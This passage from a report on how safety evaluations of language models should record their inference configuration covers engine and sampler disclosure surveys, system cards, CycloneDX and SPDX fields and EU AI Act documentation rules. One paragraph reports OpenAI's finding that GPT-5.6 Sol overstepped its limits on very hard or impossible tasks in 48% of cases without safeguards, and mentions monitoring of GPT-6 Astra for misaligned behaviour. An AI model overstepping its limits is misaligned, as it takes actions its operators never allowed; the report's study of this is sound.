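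However, a deployer can't respond to a change it doesn't know about. The hardware shop wouldn't have known that its provider had replaced an endpoint or turned on a compressed cache. Providers should therefore either retest after such changes or announce them so that customers can retest. Engine developers have a similar responsibility, since a new default can affect every model that runs on their software. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's engine, whose team retests existing configurations that depend on a changed component and then releases the update to a limited share of traffic. The listed checks cover error rates, abnormal outputs and speed, but not refusals.

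The fairest way to divide the testing is by who controls the settings. A developer that hosts its own model should test the settings it accepts and block the rest. A developer that releases weights should test a few named configurations and publish the prompts and scoring method so that others can repeat the test. Deployers should then test what they add or change, including their system prompts.

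Even a short test is worthwhile for a small deployer. If a new configuration gave harmful answers to 5% of hostile requests, 60 independent prompts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The test would be too small to distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate, but the deployer could use it to catch a serious failure before customers encountered it.

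## What do developers and researchers disclose today?

Deployers can compare their own configuration with the tested one only if the testers published it. Researchers who run open models often report the temperature but not the inference engine. Developers of hosted models publish long safety reports, but outsiders usually can't tell exactly which version of the model the results describe.

### Engines in research papers

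Besides comparing engines, Pape and colleagues surveyed more than 35,000 papers that five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing accepted between 2023 and 2025. They kept only papers that contained a keyword such as "LLM" or "Llama". They then used a language model to identify, from the full text, 9,018 papers in which the researchers had run an open model themselves.

The same language model searched these papers for the name of an engine and for a link to the authors' code. If the link led to GitHub, a program looked in the repository for a file describing the software environment, such as a list of required packages.

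| What the paper offered | Papers | What the survey looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 2,257 | An engine named in the text | 820 (36%) |
| A GitHub repository that was deleted, empty or without code | 460 | An engine named in the text | 180 (39%) |
| A GitHub repository with code | 5,638 | A file describing the environment | 3,860 (68%) |
| A link to another site | 663 | Nothing further | – |

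That leaves 1,778 repositories with code but no description of the environment. Some of the accompanying papers may name an engine in their text, but the survey reports this only for papers without usable code. Another 1,717 papers, 19% of the total, had neither usable code nor a named engine.

The survey's criteria for disclosure were lenient. It counted hosts and routers as engines, so a paper that named only Together AI passed. It also accepted any environment file, including one that lists vLLM without a version number. vLLM's defaults have changed between versions, so two people who install from the same file a few months apart could measure different refusal rates.

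Among the 820 papers that named an engine and had no code, 39% used Hugging Face's Transformers and 18% used vLLM. The two have different sampler defaults, which a reader who guesses the wrong engine will get.

The researchers checked 50 papers by hand at each stage. They agreed with 88% of the language model's decisions about relevance, 96% about code and 94% about engines. Most of the relevance errors were relevant papers that the language model missed, often because it didn't recognise the model named in the paper, so the true number of relevant papers is probably above 9,018. The survey covers machine learning research in general, and safety papers may disclose more or less.

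Naming the engine takes little space. Pape and colleagues describe their own survey model in one sentence that gives the exact checkpoint, the compression method, the engine (vLLM 0.13.0) and the decoding method (greedy).

### Settings in benchmark papers

The audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began after two researchers spent an afternoon trying to decide which of two reports to cite and couldn't. The reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. They had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

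One auditor read twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, along with their repositories. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older tests with fixed questions. The auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories. The category for inference settings covers the model, engine, sampler settings, seed, run date and number of attempts per task.

Only the papers for the agent benchmarks WebArena and AgentBench got full marks for reporting inference settings. Nine others got half marks and one got none. Authors usually gave a temperature or wrote "greedy decoding", but left out the engine, the seed, the limit on answer length and the date.

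A paper could get full marks without a complete record. AgentBench did so by stating a temperature of 0 and making one attempt per task, although it named no engine for the open models, no seed and no date. The SWE-bench paper also described greedy decoding and one attempt per task but got half marks, partly because it didn't name an engine. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they disagreed about AgentBench before settling on full marks. If they had applied the stricter rule to both papers, at most one of the twelve would have passed.

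Agent tests also need an environment for the model to act in, such as a simulated website or desktop. None of the eight agent papers identified that environment by a hash. Several gave a Docker tag, which names a packaged copy of the software. Like a branch name in a model repository, a tag can later point to a different copy.

The audit is a pilot, with one auditor and a single pass. It covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks. Later papers that report scores on them may disclose more. The auditor found missing information about settings but no false statements.

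Documentation also appears sparse in a much larger collection, the public database described in EvalEval's guide *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*. The database turns published scores into structured records and leaves a blank wherever the source omits a detail. According to the guide, only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation. The guide asks developers for setup variants, prompts, decoding settings, the evaluation software and its version, seeds, and code.

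An all-or-nothing count like this can make disclosure look rarer than it is. If authors supplied each of the six items 56% of the time, independently, only 3% of scores would have all six. The guide also doesn't state how many scores the database holds or how it decides that a record is complete. The figure is good evidence that complete records are rare, but it doesn't show which settings are usually missing.

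### Can outsiders tell which hosted model was tested?

Users of a hosted model can't inspect its weights or its engine, so they depend on what the developer publishes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) measured how well that works. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour. The change could be to the weights, the system prompt, a safety filter or the rule that routes requests between models.

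The study covers nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One person answered 29 questions about each, using public documents and ordinary access to the application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests. The questions concern version names, changelogs, differences between the API and the chatbot, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The rater recorded a source for every score, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

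| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compare safety results between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Document a fixed version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| List which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-related changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot that they tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
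| State which snapshot their chatbot runs | 0 of 7 |
| Let an outsider match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Total scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of a possible 37, with an average of 16.4. Only Mistral and DeepSeek reported no quantitative safety results.

Developers announce new models more reliably than they describe changes to existing ones. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in a particular version's behaviour. DeepSeek does list its releases. Over nineteen months, it made ten documented releases under the same alias, `deepseek-chat`. If an evaluator reported only that alias, without a date, readers could not tell which release had produced the score.

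Abraham and Bucknall also tried to trace each developer's latest safety evaluation to a model that customers could use. They call this link a chain of custody. For the chain to be complete, the evaluation has to give a unique identifier for the tested model, customers have to be able to call that model through the API, and the document has to describe the tests well enough for an outsider to repeat them. They didn't find a complete chain at any of the nine developers.

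GPT-5 is the main example. OpenAI published a system card of about forty pages with safety scores for several variants and many categories of harm. The card calls the tested models `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but customers call dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't link the two sets of names. If an auditor tested that snapshot and found twice the published rate of harmful answers, they couldn't tell whether the model got worse after OpenAI tested it or whether OpenAI tested a different snapshot.

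OpenAI's usage policies add a smaller difficulty because they apply to the whole service, not to particular snapshots. An outsider can't tell which revision of the policies was in force when OpenAI ran the tests. If the graders used those policies to decide what counted as unsafe, a later revision could change the score even if the model's answers stayed the same.

Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names have referred to fixed snapshots, and it states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous-capability results, however, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some with the safeguards removed. This sensibly avoids underestimating what a model could do, but those scores don't measure the product that customers use.

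The study has several limits:

- A co-author checked that the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the developers again independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.
- A zero means that the rater found no public evidence. The developer may still keep careful internal records.
- Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study, which made some of its practices harder to check.
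- The researchers consulted the cards in May 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The 29 questions also focus on the model's identity, and none covers whether a developer states the temperature or system prompt used in its safety tests. A developer could name the exact snapshot it tested and still omit most of the inference configuration.

### The same model at different hosts

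Abraham and Bucknall applied four further criteria to seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Six met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

Disclosure was weakest for quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Only Together AI disclosed it for individual models. It lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as running in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq offers the same weights without stating the precision. The omission could matter for safety, since Kadadekar found that compression can weaken refusals. Abraham and Bucknall argue that Together AI's practice shows the other six could disclose precision too, and that they are choosing not to document it. This seems right, because a host has to know the format to load the model.

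Hosts also differ in ways that a model's name doesn't show. Azure OpenAI applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a harmful-answer rate measured on one may not hold for the other, even with the same GPT-5 snapshot. Retirement dates differ too. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it as available until 10 September, 143 days later.

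### What developers state in system cards

Recent system cards describe parts of the inference configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the two products "two configurations" of one model, with different safeguards. The current versions also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Results for either product therefore need to be labeled with its name, because "the model" could refer to either.

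Such labels are easy to mix up. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also changed the reasoning effort listed for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, from "max" to "high". Anyone who had tried to reproduce that result from the original card would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic listed the corrections in a dated changelog, so readers of the first version could see what had changed.

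Anthropic also reports that a system prompt changed a safety result. It tested how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in its claude.ai app and through the API. Safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling "relative to the API without a system prompt", in both single questions and longer conversations. The hardware shop's assistant would use the API with the shop's own system prompt, so the app results wouldn't apply to it, and the results without a prompt would describe it only approximately.

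OpenAI's safeguards vary from model to model. It adapted the safeguards for GPT-5.6 to the capabilities of each of the model's three sizes. For GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour that runs whenever outside customers use the model with tools. Anyone who tested Astra without this monitoring wouldn't be testing the service those customers use.

A comparison on OpenAI's launch page for Astra shows why a result should state which safeguards were active. In OpenAI's test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is very hard or impossible, the company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The sentence doesn't state whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If it did, the gap reflects a difference between the models, but otherwise some of the gap could come from the safeguards.

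According to 4o4-ai's commentary on the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI also describes its tests as "evaluations we ran in an offline setting", meaning outside the live service. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same model with additional parallel computation, and OpenAI tested it separately only where that setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". For other risks, readers have to assume that the GPT-5.5 results carry over to Pro. They may well do so, but OpenAI decides which risks to retest, and the quoted wording gives no threshold for a material impact.

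Google gives less detail about the tested version, at least in the cards that Abraham and Bucknall read. The card for Gemini 3 Pro identifies the model by its family name. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares its refusal rates and other safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which helps customers decide whether to upgrade. But if the family name covers several snapshots, they can't tell which two Google compared.

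### An open model that comes with its settings

Developers of open models can publish the configuration as files. The Indian company Gnani.AI did this with Evon v3.3, a model for English and eight Indian languages. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), the release includes identifiers for the checkpoint and tokenizer, the chat template, the decoding settings and the commit of the evaluation code.

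The report also states the limits of its safety results. Evon scored 86.5% on IndicSafe, a test with 5,965 examples in 12 Indian languages. Raj and colleagues warn that such scores measure "one dataset and one decoding configuration". They advise deployers to test the exact copy of the model, compression, prompt template, languages and subject area they will use. They also advise logging the model version, compression, template and decoding settings so that deployers can investigate incidents.

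A separate experiment in the report shows why the decoding settings should include the limit on answer length. The team trained a model to judge other models' answers. Its score on JudgeBench, a test for such judges, fell from 88.3 to 83.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because the limit cut off some of its answers before the verdict. A model card that gave only the temperature and top-p wouldn't have explained the drop.

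Gnani.AI also plans to release a copy of Evon with most of its weights at 8 bits. The copy's average accuracy across 32 benchmarks was almost identical to the original's. Deployers should still repeat the safety tests on the copy, because a model can refuse less often even when its quality scores stay steady.

Developers already state most parts of the configuration somewhere, as these examples show.

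| Part | Who states it | What they state |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluations used the final released snapshot, with some exceptions |
| System prompt | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 5 | Results with the app's prompt and with none |
| Chat template | Raj and colleagues, for Evon v3.3 | The template is part of the release |
| Sampler settings | Raj and colleagues, for Evon v3.3 | The decoding settings are part of the release |
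| Reasoning effort | Anthropic, for Claude Fable 5 | The effort level that did best on Vending-Bench |
| Engine | Raj and colleagues, for Evon v3.3 | vLLM, for generating answers during reinforcement learning |
| Safeguards | Anthropic, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable has additional safeguards |

The rows for reasoning effort and the engine are weaker examples of safety disclosure than the others. Vending-Bench measures capability, and the engine that generated answers during training may not be the one that ran the safety tests.

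### A paper that lists its missing settings

Researchers who test a model through a host can't record everything, but they can say what is missing, as Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) did in an appendix to *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B through Together AI on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark.

| Status | Settings |
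|---|---|
| Stated | Model names, temperature (0.2), longest answer (768 tokens), full text of the safety system prompt |
| Left to the host's defaults | Top-p, top-k, seed, stop sequences, repetition penalty |
| Not retained | The host's revision of each model, quantization, hardware |

The appendix also mentions that the team's software automatically added a "no think" directive to Qwen's system message. In another experiment, the directive was still present in a condition that was supposed to have no system prompt, so Broadwater and Broadwater call that condition "no safety prompt".

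The missing settings could affect the paper's main result, which concerns rare failures. The researchers collected five answers to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150. Qwen's share of unsafe answers hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554, which means that many of these prompts draw unsafe answers only occasionally. A low top-p can remove unlikely tokens, as it did in the hardware shop example, so the researchers might have seen fewer of these rare failures on a host with a lower default top-p.

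Someone repeating the experiment could look up Together AI's current defaults, but those defaults might have changed since the original run. The researchers could have avoided part of this problem by setting top-p, top-k and the repetition penalty themselves. They might also have been able to record the quantization, since Together AI was the only host in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that disclosed it.

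## Can CycloneDX and SPDX record the configuration?

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for bills of materials, can record most of an inference configuration. Both can list the engine, its version, and hashes of the chat template and system prompt. Neither has a standard field for temperature or top-p, so developers have to choose their own way to record them, and software may not be able to compare the results.

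### How a bill of materials is built

A bill of materials lets a company find out quickly which of its products contain a faulty piece of software. It has four basic elements:

- A component is one item on the list, such as a checkpoint, an inference engine or a file.
- An identifier names the component exactly. Both formats accept package URLs. For example, `pkg:pypi/vllm@0.13.0` means version 0.13.0 of vLLM from PyPI, where developers publish Python software.
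- A hash lets a reader check that a copy of the component is identical to the one on the list.
- A relationship connects components, such as an engine and the checkpoint it runs.

The OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, maintains CycloneDX, which has covered machine learning models since version 1.5. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 a formal standard. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, and ISO (2026) has put a draft of SPDX 3.0 to a ballot as an international standard.

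### What CycloneDX records about a model

CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, treats a model repository as one component of type `machine-learning-model`. The developer can list the repository's files as components inside it. In the guide's example for Qwen-7B, config.json and the weights have different commit identifiers, so someone comparing two bills of materials could see whether config.json, the weights or both had changed.

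If a repository offers several compressed copies of a model, each can have its own component. A safety claim can then name the file Qwen3-8B-Q4_K_M.gguf instead of just "Qwen3-8B". The `pedigree` field records which model a copy came from, so a deployer could notice that the published safety results are for the original.

A model component can also contain a `modelCard` object with three main parts:

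- `modelParameters` describes the model's task, architecture, datasets, inputs and outputs.
- `quantitativeAnalysis` contains test scores and charts.
- `considerations` covers uses, limitations, ethical risks and energy consumption.

Each test score has a name and a value, and can also have a confidence interval and a `slice`, which identifies the part of the test data that the score covers. No separate field records the test conditions. The guide's example gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on "MMLU (5-shot)". MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and "5-shot" means that the prompt included five worked examples. This part of the test setup appears only in the score's name. A developer could name a safety score "attack success rate (vLLM 0.13.0, temperature 0.6)" in the same way. People would understand the name, but software couldn't reliably compare it with another developer's wording.

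The example also mistakenly gives the score of 58.2 a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72, apparently because someone confused the 95% confidence level with the score. For a test of about 14,000 questions, the interval should be roughly 57.4 to 59.0. Software that checks only each field's data type would accept the wrong numbers.

The same guide's entries for Qwen-7B warn that greedy decoding can cause endless repetition and describe the model as "highly sensitive to sampling parameters", but the entry for the MMLU score doesn't include the sampler settings. The guide also suggests 4-bit compression to save energy without mentioning that the safety tests should be repeated, although Kadadekar found that compression can sharply reduce refusals.

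CycloneDX based the `modelCard` object on a now-archived toolkit from Google's TensorFlow project. It plans to improve the object, partly by letting developers record the names, formats and default values of a model's configuration parameters. That could eventually give developers a suitable field for sampler settings.

### Which settings have official names?

CycloneDX lets developers attach extra information to a component as properties, which are name-value pairs. Its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* lists the official property names for AI models. They all begin with `cdx:ai-ml`, which the table leaves out.

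| Part of the configuration | Official property |
|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | `model:hyperparameter:quantization` |
| Precision of the key-value cache | None |
| Context length | `model:hyperparameter:context_length` |
| Tokenizer | `model:tokenizer` and others |
| Chat template | `model:template:chat` marks the template, and `tokenizer:hyperparameter:chat_template` contains its text |
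| System prompt | None |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalty | None |

The list reserves the prefix `cdx:ai-ml:prompt` for prompt properties but doesn't define any. The lack of a cache property matters because cache precision alone can change how often a model refuses, as Xu and colleagues found.

For settings without an official name, developers can use the placeholder `model:hyperparameter:_undefined:<NAME>` and choose `<NAME>` themselves. One developer might write `temperature` and another `temp`. Both bills would be valid, but a program searching for one name would miss the other. Temperature also fits poorly under "hyperparameter" because the list defines hyperparameters as settings that determine how a model is structured and loaded before training or inference begins, whereas temperature takes effect while the model generates text.

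CycloneDX's guide and its official property list conflict on some of the properties that do have names. The guide gives `model:template:chat` the value "ChatML", the name of a common conversation format, but the official list requires true or false. A program written to follow the list might reject the guide's example. The name "ChatML" also wouldn't identify the exact template, whereas a hash would.

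There are also smaller inconsistencies. The guide calls a property `languages`, but its official name is `language`. The list defines `tune_method` but uses `tuning_method` in an example. These slips don't affect safety results, but they show how easily two careful people can produce records that don't match.

### Recording the engine and the test run

An inference engine is ordinary software, so a bill of materials can easily list it as a component with a name and version. But readers can't tell from a list of components what the developer did with them. If a bill lists both vLLM and llama.cpp, the developer could have used either to run the safety tests.

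CycloneDX has a section called `formulation` for describing processes. CycloneDX's guide uses it to describe how a developer trained a model, in three steps:

1. List everything used, including software, hardware and data. The example includes a container image identified by its hash, version 2.10.0 of the PyTorch library, and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.
2. Describe the process as a `workflow`, made up of tasks with inputs, steps and outputs.
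3. Add a `runtimeTopology`, which records how the parts depended on one another while the process ran.

The guide says a workflow can also describe model evaluation. A developer who tested the same checkpoint in two engines could give each test its own workflow, with its own sampler settings. This is better than attaching one temperature to the model component, because readers might mistake that value for the recommended temperature.

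The training example also shows the risk of filling in these records by hand. It gives the version of NCCL, a library that graphics processors use to exchange data, as 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in two others. Someone copying an engine version by hand could easily make the same kind of mistake. It would be safer for the testing software to write the workflow from the values it just used.

A deployer who rents a model from a host may not know which engine runs it. CycloneDX lets whoever writes a bill of materials mark a group of components as complete, incomplete or unknown. The hardware shop could list the hosted model and mark the rest as unknown, so readers wouldn't assume that a missing engine meant there was nothing to report.

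### What SPDX records about a model

SPDX 3 groups its fields into profiles by subject. Its AI profile describes a model as an `AIPackage`. The SPDX AI Working Group's SPDX page has a minimal example for a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. The example records a hyperparameter, `epoch`, as 100 and a test score, `f1`, as 0.4669192.

Both entries are name-value pairs, so a developer could add `temperature` with the value 0.6. But SPDX's *hyperparameter* page defines a hyperparameter as a setting chosen before training that controls how the model learns, such as the learning rate, and SPDX kept this definition in version 3.0.1. Someone who followed it strictly might read a temperature of 0.6 as a training setting, because some training methods also sample text from the model.

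The profile's safety field, *safetyRiskAssessment*, records the result of a general risk assessment. According to SPDX's page on the field, the assessment follows a European Union method for product safety, and its categories differ from those in the EU's AI Act. A developer could record a hardware shop's assistant as low risk, but the field has no place for the test prompts, the rate of harmful answers or the inference configuration.

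A bill can also meet the profile's conformance rules without describing any of these things, because the rules listed on SPDX's *AI* page concern only licences. Each model needs one licence that its supplier declared and one that the bill's author concluded was correct.

SPDX's Build profile comes closer to describing a test run. It records how someone turned source code into a program, with fields for the build's parameters, a hash of its configuration file, its start and end times, and the machine's environment variables. A record of a safety test needs nearly the same information. However, a test isn't a build, so other people's software might misinterpret the record.

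SPDX 3.1 may make the configuration easier to record. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate for testing in January and warned that some features might change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new profiles for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations. The service profile is meant to cover deployment configuration, which could help with hosted models. The safety profile is aimed at standards for cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial control systems. It links safety documents to the parts of a system they depend on, and a model's safety claim needs the same kind of link.

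Bennet also lists the AI profile among the updated profiles, with improved provenance and closer alignment with rules such as the EU AI Act. The presentation doesn't mention a field for sampler settings. Security for AI agents is planned for the second release candidate.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests the hardware shop's model in vLLM 0.13.0 with the shop's system prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The following CycloneDX fragment declares that configuration. Angle brackets mark values the developer would fill in.

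```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "model",
      "name": "example/shop-model",
      "version": "<commit identifier>"
    }
  },
  "formulation": [{
    "components": [
      {
        "type": "application",
        "bom-ref": "engine",
        "name": "vllm",
        "version": "0.13.0",
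        "purl": "pkg:pypi/vllm@0.13.0"
      },
      {
        "type": "file",
        "bom-ref": "template",
        "name": "chat_template.jinja",
        "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash>"}],
        "properties": [
          {"name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:template:chat", "value": "true"}
        ]
      },
      {
        "type": "file",
        "bom-ref": "system-prompt",
        "name": "system-prompt.txt",
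        "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<hash>"}]
      }
    ],
    "workflows": [{
      "bom-ref": "safety-test",
      "uid": "safety-test-1",
      "taskTypes": ["test"],
      "runtimeTopology": [
        {"ref": "engine",
         "dependsOn": ["model", "template", "system-prompt"]}
      ],
      "properties": [
        {"name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:_undefined:temperature",
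         "value": "0.6"},
        {"name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:_undefined:top_p",
         "value": "0.9"},
        {"name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:_undefined:max_tokens",
         "value": "2048"}
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Each `bom-ref` is a label that other parts of the document can refer to. The `runtimeTopology` entry uses these labels to link the engine to the checkpoint, template and system prompt it ran with.

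The table shows which entries are standard and how a developer could record the same facts in SPDX.

| Entry | Status in CycloneDX | SPDX equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Standard | An `AIPackage` |
| Engine and version | Standard fields, but nothing marks the program as an inference engine | A software package with a version |
| Template hash | Standard, with an official property to mark the template | A file with a hash, and an improvised label |
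| System prompt hash | Standard hash, but only the file name identifies the prompt | A file with a hash, and an improvised label |
| Test run | Standard | Relationships marked as applying to testing |
| Sampler settings | Improvised names | Improvised `hyperparameter` entries |

One advantage of SPDX is that it lets developers mark whether a relationship applies during testing or at runtime. A single document could therefore link the model to vLLM for testing and to llama.cpp at runtime, and a reader would see that the tested and deployed configurations differ.

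Unlike a full declaration, the fragment leaves out the graphics processor, the cache precision, the values passed to the template and all the settings that vLLM filled in by default. It also includes only a hash of the system prompt, not the text, so a reader couldn't tell from it what instructions the model was given.

Another developer could put the same settings somewhere else. The temperature, for example, could reasonably go in a CycloneDX workflow, which can list its inputs as named parameters. Until CycloneDX specifies one place and one set of names for these settings, a program that compares bills of materials from several developers will need special rules for each developer.

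### Can a safety claim point to a configuration?

A list of settings doesn't show which claims depend on them. CycloneDX has a feature called attestations, which lets someone make a statement about a product and attach evidence. It was added in version 1.6, according to CycloneDX's *Releases* page.

Each claim in an attestation has a target, a statement about it, and links to evidence. The shop's developer could define the target as an application made up of the checkpoint, engine, template and system prompt from the fragment. The statement might be "fewer than 2% harmful answers on these 1,000 prompts", with the test report as evidence. The claim would then apply to one configuration, and a deployer using another engine could see that it didn't cover theirs.

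The format lets developers connect a claim to a configuration but doesn't require it. A developer could instead make the checkpoint alone the target. The attestation would still be valid, but readers would again have to guess which configurations it covered. A developer can also sign an attestation, which helps show who made the claim but not whether users get the configuration it describes.

CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for fall 2026, with approval by Ecma International expected in December. Every finding in a document will include who made it, when, with what method and tool, and where the evidence is. Two parties will also be able to record conflicting findings in one document. If the developer measured 2% harmful answers at temperature 0.5 and an auditor measured 27% at temperature 2, a reader could see both results and look for the reason they differ.

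CycloneDX 2.0 will also distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what someone has observed it doing. The permitted behaviour includes the tools it may call and the actions that need human approval. These details matter for safety tests of agents, but they don't replace sampler settings. The announcement doesn't mention a standard field for temperature.

### The G7's minimum elements

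In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for AI systems' bills of materials. The list is voluntary and has seven clusters. It supplements the general minimum elements for software, because an AI system is software that also contains models and datasets.

The inference engine is a software component, so the general elements, which include a component's name and version, already cover it. A bill of materials that described the model in detail but left out the engine would therefore be incomplete as an ordinary software bill of materials.

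A bill of materials is harder to keep up to date for an AI system because the system can change without a new software release. Many companies produce a bill each time they build a new version of a product. If the hardware shop edits its system prompt without building a new version, the old bill stays in place with the wrong hash. The shop would need to issue a new bill whenever it changed the prompt, and its host would need to do the same whenever it changed the engine.

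### What generated bills contain today

Most developers are unlikely to write these documents by hand, so what gets recorded depends largely on what software can fill in. OWASP offers a generator that takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and collects information from its repository, including the model card, licence, configuration details and links. It then writes a CycloneDX bill of materials and scores its completeness out of 100.

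Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran this generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, 2026). The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. The table shows where the points came from. The last column is the points available multiplied by the average share of fields present.

| Category | Points available | Average share present | Average points |
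|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57 points, and penalties for missing fields lower the average to 54.3. The required fields include the name of the format and the bill's serial number, so every bill got 20 points even if it contained no useful information about the model.

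A field can also be present but contain nothing useful. Almost every bill had a model description, but only 211, or 0.22%, had one that was more than placeholder text.

Hyperparameters, the most relevant field for the inference configuration, appeared in 25.4% of the bills. Erfan and colleagues counted whether the field was present, not which settings it contained, so the share that recorded a temperature could be much lower. Only 9.8% had an entry in the safety risk assessment field, and 16.7% listed technical limitations.

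The generator probably caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 bills contained an intended use or a test metric, although Hugging Face advises developers in its guide to include both in their model cards, and some developers presumably did. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear.

But developers' documentation matters too. A safety risk assessment appeared in 28.6% of the bills for models with a licence, a declared dataset and a link to a paper, compared with 1.3% for models with none of the three. The same generator produced both groups of bills, so it can find safety information in at least some repositories where developers have provided it.

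A better generator could record more of the configuration from a repository, for example by hashing the chat template and copying the temperature and top-p from generation_config.json. But this would be the configuration the developer recommends, which may not be the one used in the safety tests.

The scoring system also gives developers little reason to add this information themselves. The fields that Erfan and colleagues measured include the tokenizer and vocabulary size, but not the inference engine, the chat template or the system prompt. The developer of the hardware shop's model could declare all three without improving the model's score.

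Software that runs during the test could record the configuration better than software that reads the repository afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that does this for training. It produces a signed bill of materials while the model is being trained and records the datasets, the software environment and file hashes. An evaluation program could do the same. llama.cpp already logs the chat template and the final sampler settings when it loads a model, so the program would mainly need to copy those values into a workflow like the one above.

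## What do laws, codes and reporting standards ask for?

The European Union's documentation rules for AI models don't explicitly require developers to record the chat template or the sampler settings. They come closest for the most capable models, whose developers can commit to giving regulators a system prompt and a description of how they ran their safety tests. Researchers have also proposed voluntary reporting formats, but two recent ones have no field for most of the inference configuration.

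### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, they have to prepare two sets of documents:

- Technical documentation covers the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The developer provides it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, which supervises these models.
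- Information for downstream providers goes to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, such as the firm behind the hardware shop's assistant. It has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do.

Neither set has to be public. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the first, which include the model's architecture, training data and energy use but no inference settings. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also have to provide "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies", the evaluation results and, where applicable, an explanation of how the system's software components fit together. For the evaluation description, the annex mentions only criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations, not the inference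 engine or temperature.

*Annex XII*, the European Commission's list for downstream providers, includes "the versions of relevant software" related to using the model, where applicable, which would plausibly cover an inference engine. It also includes the format of inputs and outputs, which could cover the chat template, although the examples given are text, images and the length of the context window. The list doesn't include evaluation results, which a regulator can receive without the software versions that a deployer gets.

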